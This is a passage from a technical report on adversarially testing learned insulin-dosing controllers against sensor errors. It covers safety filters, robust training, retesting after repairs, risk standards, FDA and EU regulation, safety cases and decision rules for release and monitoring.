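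In another experiment, Phan and colleagues used a simulated pendulum to show that a safety component can keep a network from learning to avoid dangerous actions. During training, the component replaced every dangerous action with a safe one, and the network learned only from the safe actions. When tested without the component, the network chose a dangerous action in all 1,000 runs. A network that received a penalty for each dangerous action chose none. An engineer who trains a controller with a safety component should therefore also test the controller without it, to find out how much the controller's safety depends on that component.

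### A safety filter

A safety filter checks each proposed dose and blocks or discourages those with a dangerous predicted outcome. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on controllers that already had safety built into their training. "Safe" reinforcement learning maximises the total reward while it keeps a separate measure of harm, the cost, below a limit $d$:

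$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d$$

Both are averages over the training conditions, so the limit promises nothing about a different patient.

Kwon and colleagues trained controllers with eight such methods, each on one virtual patient per age group and type of diabetes, and tested them on nine others. The controllers recommended mealtime insulin and food, which the virtual patient could decline. With seven of the methods, time in range was 83% to 89% on the training patients and 74% to 78% on the new ones, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. With the eighth, it stayed below 40% on both. Training on more than one patient, with more variety among them, might have reduced the loss. Still, the result shows that a controller can meet its safety limit in training and break it on a new patient.

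Their filter uses a second network to predict the patient's glucose after each of the most likely recommendations. If the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the filter makes that recommendation less likely. If the current reading is below 60, the filter blocks all insulin and recommends 15 grams of carbohydrate. Between 60 and 80, it switches its predictions off because small errors in that range made it overreact.

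For virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, the filter raised time in range by 3 to 8 points with six of the methods and made almost no difference with the other two. The average gain across all eight was about 4.5 points. The largest gains, 13.5 and 14.2 points, came with two of the methods in patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range rose with every method, but glucose swung more widely with three of them. A cruder filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter. Its rules corrected high glucose too strongly and then required food when glucose dropped, so the patient's glucose swung between too high and too low.

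Kwon and colleagues tested the filter on new patients but not on sensor errors, though the effect of a sensor error can be worked out from the filter's design. They prove that a permitted dose keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL with a chosen probability, as long as the prediction exceeds true glucose by no more than a set margin. With a threshold of 80, that margin is 10. The second network predicts changes in glucose and adds them to the latest reading, so if that reading is 18 too high, the forecast starts 18 too high. Even if the network predicts every change perfectly, a predicted low of 80 could then be a true low of 62.

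Zhou and colleagues tested a filter, or safety engine, that predicts dangerous glucose levels, plans a path back to the target range and replaces the controller's doses with its own. They reran 6,545 simulations in which a fault had caused harm, such as a frozen reading or an error of 32 or 64 mg/dL in the controller's copy of the glucose value. The engine prevented the harm in 92.8% of them, compared with 50.9% for a set of fixed rules. Glucose still fell below 54 mg/dL in 370 runs with the rules, but in none with the engine. However, the engine received accurate readings while the controller received false ones, so a patient would need a second sensor or a very reliable fault detector to get the same protection in practice.

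### Training with errors

The remaining repairs change the controller itself. The easier one is to train it with random sensor errors. In the prostate cancer study, this recovered most of the benefit lost to such errors, but it reduced the benefit by 4.4 months when readings were accurate. It is also much less reliable against errors that follow a pattern.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, compared several kinds of training on four simulated robot tasks. Their main adversary links its errors over time. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, the adversary must obey

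$$\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert$$

as well as a fixed cap on the size of each error. This resembles the cap on change for a CGM, except that the permitted change grows as long as there are errors. In a long run it would stop restricting the adversary at all, so a tester with data on real sensors would do better to keep it fixed.

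TCRL, their training method, uses a network to estimate the highest future safety cost that permitted errors could cause, and trains the controller to keep that estimate below a limit. It also restricts how regular the rewards are over time and how abruptly their pattern changes, in order to make the controller harder to exploit. In one task, a ball has to run fast without crossing a boundary. The last three columns of the table give the safety cost, where lower is better:

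| Training | Score without errors | Random errors | Step-by-step adversary | Time-linked adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1,132 | 5.20 | 10.59 | 241.54 |
| Random errors | 1,120 | 0.18 | 141.37 | 140.37 |
| Step-by-step adversary | 1,008 | 0.00 | 4.58 | 29.32 |
| TCRL | 1,032 | 0.00 | 6.62 | 1.56 |

Training with random errors made the controller almost perfect against random errors but left it highly vulnerable to both adversaries. In a simulated car task, its cost under the time-linked adversary was 38.42 after this training, compared with 2.72 after ordinary training.

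TCRL had the lowest cost against the time-linked adversary in all four tasks. The controller trained on the step-by-step adversary, which picks each error to maximise estimated future cost, did better than TCRL against that adversary in every task. The choice of error set therefore matters in training as well as in testing. TCRL also lowered the score by 7% to 17% when there were no sensor errors. Nobody has yet shown that these results hold for insulin, where a dose acts for hours.

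### Searching again

After any repair, the tester has to search the whole system for failures again, with the filter, fault detector and fallback in place. Replaying the old failures is a useful first step, since a repair that doesn't stop them hasn't worked. But the old error sequences exploited weaknesses in the old controller, as the toy fault detector showed, and the new worst case may be quite different.

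The errors must also reach every component that uses the sensor. If the simulation sends false readings to the controller and true ones to the filter, it tests a device whose filter has its own accurate sensor. Running that version as well can be useful, because the difference between the two results shows how much an independent sensor would help.

Some repairs make failures harder to find without making them rarer. Suppose a pump rounds each dose to the nearest 0.05 units. A tiny change in the reading usually leaves the dose unchanged, so the slope that a gradient search follows is zero almost everywhere. The search stalls, yet a reading 15% too high still produces nearly the same overdose as before. Dose caps and detection thresholds can create similar flat regions. The tester can check for this problem by running a search that needs no gradients, or by attacking the controller without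 its protective parts and replaying the resulting error sequences on the whole system. If either does more harm than the gradient search, the repair has hidden a weakness from that search.

In the TCRL tests, the time-linked adversary was meant to lower the controller's score and raise its safety cost, but TCRL's controllers scored higher under attack than with accurate readings in all four tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the controllers' cautious behaviour, which they say is an advantage under attack. The adversary may also have been weak against these controllers, because it picks its errors with the help of a network that estimates worst-case cost, and TCRL relies on the same kind of estimate in training. Testing the controllers with a different kind of search would help show whether it was.

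The tester should set aside at least one search method and some of the virtual patients before repairs begin. If engineers use every method and patient to guide their repairs, a final pass may mean only that they have fitted the controller to the test. The reserved patients should include different ages because the GlucOS limit affected adolescents unevenly. Even if none of 30 reserved patients had a failure, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5% among similar patients. Once engineers have used a reserved patient's failure to make another repair, that patient no longer provides an independent test, and the next round needs new patients.

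The report on each version of the controller should give its performance without errors beside its worst-case harm. The toy controller shows why. Its forecast adds the whole of the recent trend to the recent average, and an engineer could reduce the weight on that trend. The last column is the extra insulin that the controller gives straight away when glucose really is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute:

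| Weight on the trend | Worst final glucose (mg/dL) | Extra insulin for a real rise (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 92 | 0 |

A weight of about 0.6 is the highest that keeps this patient out of hypoglycaemia, and it preserves three-fifths of the early insulin. An engineer would have to consider both the worst case and ordinary meals to choose this value, because the worst case alone would favour a weight of 0 and ordinary meals alone would favour leaving it at 1.

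## Using the results in a safety case and a release decision

Some failures usually remain after repair and retesting. The search may still find a harmful sequence that needs larger errors than a working sensor makes, or one that affects only adolescents. The developer must then decide whether to release the controller and justify that decision to a regulator. Device makers already use a process called risk management to make such decisions, and a worst-case test supplies only part of the information this process requires.

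### Severity without a probability

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as a combination of how severe a harm is and how likely it is. Guidance on the standard splits the likelihood into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2$$

$P_1$ is the chance that the patient gets into a dangerous situation, such as being asleep with three units of unneeded insulin under the skin. $P_2$ is the chance that this situation injures the patient, who might instead wake up and eat something.

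A worst-case test helps developers judge how severe a harm could be and how it could happen. Under the standard, developers trace each harm back through the events that could cause it, and the record of a harmful error sequence already lists those events. For example, the sensor reads low while the patient lies on it, the reading rebounds when they roll over, the controller responds as if the patient had eaten, and the pump gives insulin. A team listing hazards from memory could easily miss this sequence.

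Clinicians should rate severity by the worst plausible harm, such as seizures or death, rather than by the lowest simulated value, which may fall outside the simulator's validated range.

The test doesn't estimate the probability of a failure, because the adversary picks sensor errors for the harm they do, regardless of how likely they are. If eight out of ten restarts find the same failure, the search can find it easily, but it may still be very rare in patients.

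When developers cannot estimate a probability, ISO 14971 lets them list the possible consequences and judge the risk by severity. In practice this often means treating the harm as certain. IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, treats software failures this way when assigning safety classes. But if developers treated every sensor error as certain, they could never release a closed-loop system, since a large enough error makes any controller that relies on the sensor fail.

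It is more useful to split $P_1$ again, into the probability that real sensors produce the false readings and the probability that the controller then gives the same dose as in the simulation. For an ordinary controller the second probability is 1. Sensor records can help to estimate the first.

### Limiting the probability with sensor records

The toy controller's worst pattern is half an hour of readings 15% low followed by half an hour 15% high. With true glucose flat at 120 mg/dL, the reading jumps from 102 to 138 in five minutes. Even after a meal, glucose rises by only about 15 mg/dL in that time, so a jump of 36 is almost certainly a sensor error. Developers can count such jumps in stored CGM readings without any blood tests. The pattern always includes such a jump at this glucose level, so it cannot occur more often than the jumps do.

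Suppose that 20 of 100,000 recorded nights contain a jump of this size. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 29 in 100,000, or about 1,060 nights a year among 10,000 users. The developer then adds similar jumps to simulated nights at random times, and glucose falls below 54 mg/dL on one in 50 of those nights. That suggests up to 21 such episodes a year among these users. Clinicians still have to judge whether that number is acceptable.

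By the rule of three, even 3,000 nights without a jump are compatible with a jump on one night in 1,000, which would mean 3,650 nights with a jump each year across the same users. To show that jumps occur on fewer than one night a year across all these users, the developer would need about 11 million nights without one. Nights from the same sensor also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of nights from different sensors.

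Smoothing inside the sensor can hide the jumps. An average over three measurements turns the jump of 36 into three rises of 12, which look like the effect of a meal. The developer therefore needs the unsmoothed measurements, which perhaps only the sensor's maker has. Slow drift leaves no jump to count, so the developer has to compare the sensor's readings with blood tests to find it. Records from good batches of sensors cannot show how often the factory will produce a bad batch, so the developer may have to judge that risk by severity alone.

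### What regulators require, recommend and leave open

In the United States, the binding rule for automated insulin controllers is 21 CFR 862.1356, from FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). It covers software that calculates doses from glucose readings and commands a connected pump. A developer who meets its conditions can use the 510(k) route to market, which compares a new device with one already on sale. A new controller that does not meet them falls by default into the strictest device class.

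FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers anaesthesia machines and ventilators as well as insulin systems. It is guidance, so developers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

| Task for the developer | Status in the US |
|---|---|
| Set performance specifications for the glucose sensor and ensure that connected sensors meet them | Required |
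| Keep the controller safe when it receives data outside the specified bounds or loses its connection | Required |
| Show that every hazard has adequate controls, and validate those controls in the final design | Required |
| Provide clinical data from the intended users | Required |
| Collect data after release | Required if the FDA finds it necessary |
| Follow ISO 14971 and IEC 60601-1-10 | Recommended |
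| Test with sensor noise and dropouts, and in clinically relevant worst-case conditions | Recommended |
| Consider limiting the total dose, including drug that has not yet taken effect | Recommended |
| Use an optimised search for the most harmful sensor errors | Not mentioned |
| Keep worst-case harm below a stated level | Not mentioned |

IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for developing closed-loop medical controllers. According to the FDA's description of its clauses, developers specify how the controller should respond, including how far it may overshoot its target and how quickly it should settle. They also analyse the disturbances it will encounter, define a fallback mode, and log the system's variables.

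The FDA comes closest to worst-case testing when it advises developers to use a structured method to design scenarios that stress the device. An optimised search would count as such a method, but so would a carefully chosen list of scenarios. The FDA also wants the worst-case conditions tested on the final finished device, so a developer who searches in simulation should replay the worst sequences on real hardware.

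The requirement about data outside the specified bounds doesn't cover wrong readings that fall within them. A controller can meet the requirement and still respond dangerously to a reading of 138 when true glucose is 120, because 138 is within any sensible bounds. Requiring the sensor to be a cleared CGM doesn't solve this problem, because the accuracy rules for CGMs don't limit the largest 1% of errors. The 2023 guidance warns that a sensor accurate enough to use alone may not be accurate enough to drive a closed loop.

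Guidance for learned controllers is less specific. The 2023 document is not meant to give detailed advice on machine learning, but it recommends that developers describe the model and its training, explain how well the training population represents the intended patients, and discuss the test plan with the FDA. The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It made finishing that guidance a lower priority for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

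The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts closed-loop treatment devices in its highest risk class and requires makers to manage risk throughout the device's life. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in such devices as high-risk. It requires that AI to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to be tested against measures and thresholds set in advance. These AI Act requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. Neither law explicitly requires makers to search for the worst sensor errors.

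The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. According to the agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper suggests that risk rises with a device's autonomy and the consequences of a wrong output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes particular concern about AI agents whose actions control another medical device. Most learned insulin controllers are not generative, but the one that Lops and colleagues paired with a language model might raise that concern.

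### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case sets out the developer's claims about a device, the evidence for each, and the assumptions that connect them. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues present one for an insulin system in which a neural network predicts glucose and a separate algorithm sets the dose. They argue separately that the dosing algorithm is safe if the predictions are accurate and that the predictions are good enough.

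The dosing half of the safety case depends on each prediction being right when the system uses it, but the main accuracy requirement for the network concerns only its average error. A network could meet that requirement and still be badly wrong during the one hour when the sensor is faulty. Bagheri and colleagues also assume that somebody has examined the sensor elsewhere, and their robustness requirements cover different patients, meals and exercise but not sensor errors. A worst-case test can supply evidence of how wrong the predictions could be when the sensor is faulty.

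Their list of requirements also shows why clinicians should read a safety case. One item, read literally, has the controller give extra insulin while glucose is below its target, presumably the reverse of the intended requirement.

The safety case fragment below is for an imaginary learned controller and one model of continuous glucose monitor (CGM), with invented figures. The main claim is that sensor errors do not make the controller unacceptably dangerous for adults with type 1 diabetes. The argument is that the system is acceptably safe whether an error sequence is within the test's limits or outside them.

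| Claim | Argument and evidence | Assumptions | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors within the limits do not take true glucose below 54 mg/dL | If such a sequence existed, a strong search should find it. Two search methods found none in 100 virtual adults, and both found a fault planted in the controller | The simulator is accurate down to 54 mg/dL | Both methods may have missed a worse sequence |
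| The limits cover nearly all errors of a working sensor | Recorded errors show what the sensor does in use. Of 20,000 recorded days with blood tests, all but 3 fall within the limits | Future sensors and their software behave like the recorded ones | A new batch or an app update may behave differently |
| The system limits the harm from larger errors | A detected fault returns the pump to a preset rate and sounds an alarm. Sleeping users woke and responded in tests | The detector notices the fault, and the user can respond | Slow drift may go undetected |
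| The remaining failures are rare enough to accept | Sensor records limit how often they can happen, and clinicians weighed them against the benefits | The people in the records resemble the future users | Faults may be concentrated in a few people |
| The results apply to the product on sale | The developer tested the same versions of the controller, filter and sensor software | Nobody changes a component without retesting | A supplier may change one without notice |

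The three exceptions in 20,000 days in the second row are compatible with a true rate of about one in 2,600. At that rate, up to four people a day among 10,000 users could have errors outside the limits. The claim about larger errors therefore needs evidence as good as that for smaller ones.

A proof could remove the doubt in the first row, as Chen and colleagues' proof did for a controller with five preset rates. It would not change the assumption about the simulator or any of the other rows.

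### An absolute limit or a comparison with present care

A developer can define "acceptably safe" by an absolute limit, such as the 54 mg/dL in the first row, or by comparison with patients' current treatment. Regulators often use the comparison. According to Bagheri and colleagues, the FDA's most significant requirement for an artificial pancreas is that it must not make episodes of high or low glucose more frequent or more severe.

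It makes sense to compare a controller with existing treatments because false readings harm people on those treatments too, as the CGM recalls showed. In the prostate cancer study, AT50 lost far more of its benefit to random PSA errors than the learned controller did. If an absolute limit keeps a controller like the learned one off the market, patients stay on a worse treatment.

Current care and a closed-loop controller fail in different situations. Suppose someone is asleep with a pump that gives insulin at a fixed background rate, and the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high. Nobody acts on the reading, so it does no harm. A closed-loop controller could respond to the same error with extra insulin every five minutes. During the day, the same person might well act on the false reading themselves, but only a few times, and they know whether they have eaten. Developers should therefore compare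 the controller with current care separately for day and night, because better control by day could otherwise hide a new danger at night.

A fair comparison with standard care also requires searching for the worst errors for each treatment separately, within the same limits and with the same number of simulations, and comparing the two worst results. The adversary tailors its errors to the controller, so replaying them on standard care will usually make standard care look better than it is. For people who dose themselves, the simulations need a model of how they respond to alarms and odd readings, and that model may be the least reliable part of the comparison.

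Comparing a new controller only with an existing one can allow safety standards to decline. If each new controller may let glucose fall 3 mg/dL lower than the one before it, the permitted minimum can drop by 15 mg/dL over five generations without anyone approving a large change. Beating a weak comparator also proves little, since a cancer controller could outperform AT50 under PSA errors and still be fragile.

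An absolute limit on severe harm is reasonable for errors that working sensors make, because users will encounter those errors regularly and designers can address them. A comparison is fairer for gross faults, because no controller that depends on one sensor can perform well when that sensor fails completely.

### Decision rules fixed before the test

The developer and clinicians should write down what each result will lead to before anyone runs the search. They cannot take the thresholds from the FDA. FDA's *Computation of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controller Response Metrics*, a software tool from July 2026, calculates measures such as overshoot and time in the target range but supplies no pass marks. For an insulin controller, the rules for low glucose might be:

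| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Block release | A working-sensor error takes true glucose below 54 mg/dL, and the failure survives the checks |
| Add a control and retest | A working-sensor error takes true glucose below 70 but not below 54 |
| Restrict use | The failure occurs only in a group, or with a sensor model, that the developer can identify and exclude |
| Accept with monitoring | Only larger errors cause the failure, standard care does no better under them, and sensor records show that they are rare |

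High glucose needs its own thresholds. After repairing a blocked controller, the developer must search the whole system for failures again before reconsidering it for release. If a failure fits none of the table's rows, the developer should treat the controller as blocked until there is more evidence. This could happen when a failure requires larger sensor errors and there are no sensor records to put an upper limit on how often it occurs.

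The toy controller shows why the error limit has to come first. The figures below are the final glucose in mg/dL after the most harmful twelve readings, for three weights on the trend:

| Weight on the trend | Errors up to 15% | Errors up to 20% | Errors up to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 38 | Below zero |
| 0.5 | 74 | 62 | 14 |
| 0 | 92 | 86 | 62 |

If working sensors stay within 15%, the original controller, with a weight of 1, needs an added control and a retest. If they stay only within 20%, the same rules block its release. The version with half the weight passes at 15% and needs an added control at 20%. A developer who saw this table before choosing the limit would have an obvious reason to prefer 15%.

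When a rule calls for a new risk control, ISO 14971 gives an order of preference. A safer design comes first, such as one that gives the trend less weight. Protective measures such as filters and alarms come next, and warnings in the manual come last because they depend on the user. Similarly, software that refuses to connect to an untested sensor is a more reliable restriction than an instruction not to use one. For insulin controllers, the FDA also requires the labelling to prominently identify any group for whom use is unsafe.

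### What the report should contain

A reviewer needs enough detail to rerun the test and to disagree with the developer's judgement. The report should therefore include:

- the versions of the controller, safety components, sensor software and simulator
- each error limit, the evidence for it, and the kinds of fault that the test left out
- the harm measures, calculated from true glucose, and the decision rules with the date on which the developer fixed them
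- each search method, its number of simulations and restarts, and its result on a controller with a planted fault
- the worst result for each virtual patient, alongside performance with accurate readings
- the errors, readings, doses and true glucose for every harmful sequence
- the results for standard care, including which sensor errors it received
- every failure that the developer dismissed as unrealistic, with the reason
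- every failure that remains, with its severity, any limit on its probability, its controls and the decision

The failures a developer dismisses deserve the closest review, because the developer can make a poor result look good by calling the worst sequences of sensor errors implausible.

The report should also give results at several error limits. Zhao argues that a credible result includes the region in which a treatment rule remains acceptable, not only the conditions in which it does best. Doctors and patients need a short version of this information. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the conditions, such as sensor noise, in which the developer validated the device.

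### Before silent running and supervised trials

Zhao sets out six stages of evidence for treatment rules learned by reinforcement learning. Stress testing is the fourth, after the developer has defined the problem, checked what the data can support and estimated the average benefit. Studies with patients come next, followed by monitoring after release. This order protects patients because simulation can reveal harmful sequences before the studies with patients begin. The FDA notes that many of its recommendations can also support an application to test an experimental device in people.

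Patient studies can begin with silent running, in which the controller receives live readings and calculates doses but no pump delivers them. This shows how often real sensors produce the patterns that the search found harmful. If 50 people each wear the system for 28 nights and the pattern never appears, the true rate could still be as high as about one night in 470. Silent running cannot show how the controller's doses would have affected later readings, because the patient never receives them.

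The worst-case results help the designers of a supervised trial choose when to stop the pump, which patients to leave out at first, and when staff should take a blood sample instead of relying on the CGM. For example, staff could take one whenever the reading jumps after a run of low values. The FDA recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and the device enters its fallback mode.

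Such a trial is far too small to show that severe failures are rare. If none of 16 adults has a severe failure, the true share of patients affected could still be 17%. It does test whether real bodies, sensors and users match the simulation's assumptions. If they don't, the developer should correct the simulator or the error limits and repeat the search before enrolling more people.

### Turning failures into alarms and triggers

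Each failure that remains after release should have a warning sign that the device can detect. A low-glucose alarm is often the wrong choice, because it uses the same faulty reading as the controller. If the sensor drifts upwards, the display can show a steady 120 mg/dL while true glucose falls. The FDA describes a similar danger in closed-loop systems, where automatic changes in treatment keep a measurement stable and so hide a patient's decline. A better warning sign may be that the pump has given much more insulin than usual for that time of night.

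The record of the failure also shows how much time an alarm allows. If the unusual dosing becomes detectable 90 minutes before true glucose reaches 54 mg/dL, the user has to wake, understand the alarm and eat, and the sugar has to take effect, within those 90 minutes. If the instructions rely on the user to prevent harm, the FDA recommends that developers test with users to show that this control is adequate.

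Fallback modes need the same scrutiny. According to a clearance summary for the Omnipod 5 insulin system, reproduced by Innolitics, the user receives no more than the preset background insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data. That is sensible when the signal is missing, but a sensor that keeps sending wrong readings would not trigger it. The search for worst-case errors should include false readings that never stop and gaps that end just before 20 minutes.

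After release, investigators can replay a failure only if the device stored the inputs the controller received. The FDA requires insulin controllers to store their commands, malfunctions, alarms and connection losses, but its minimum list does not include the glucose readings. Developers should store the readings too, along with the software version and, where possible, the sensor's unsmoothed measurements.

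The safety case also sets the triggers for action. In the earlier example, the developer accepted a rate of up to 29 sensor jumps in 100,000 nights, or about 20 a week among 10,000 users. At that rate, only about 1% of weeks would have 32 or more jumps, so 32 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. A recall of a connected sensor, a severe injury, a new sensor model, or any update that changes how the sensor smooths its readings should trigger action regardless of the count. The developer should decide in advance which of these will pause the automatic mode and which will only start a new test.

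Changes to the controller can follow a plan agreed beforehand. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that let a developer make specified changes to AI software without a new application for each one. A plan for a learned insulin controller could permit retraining on new patient data if every retrained version undergoes a new search for worst-case sensor errors and meets the original decision rules.
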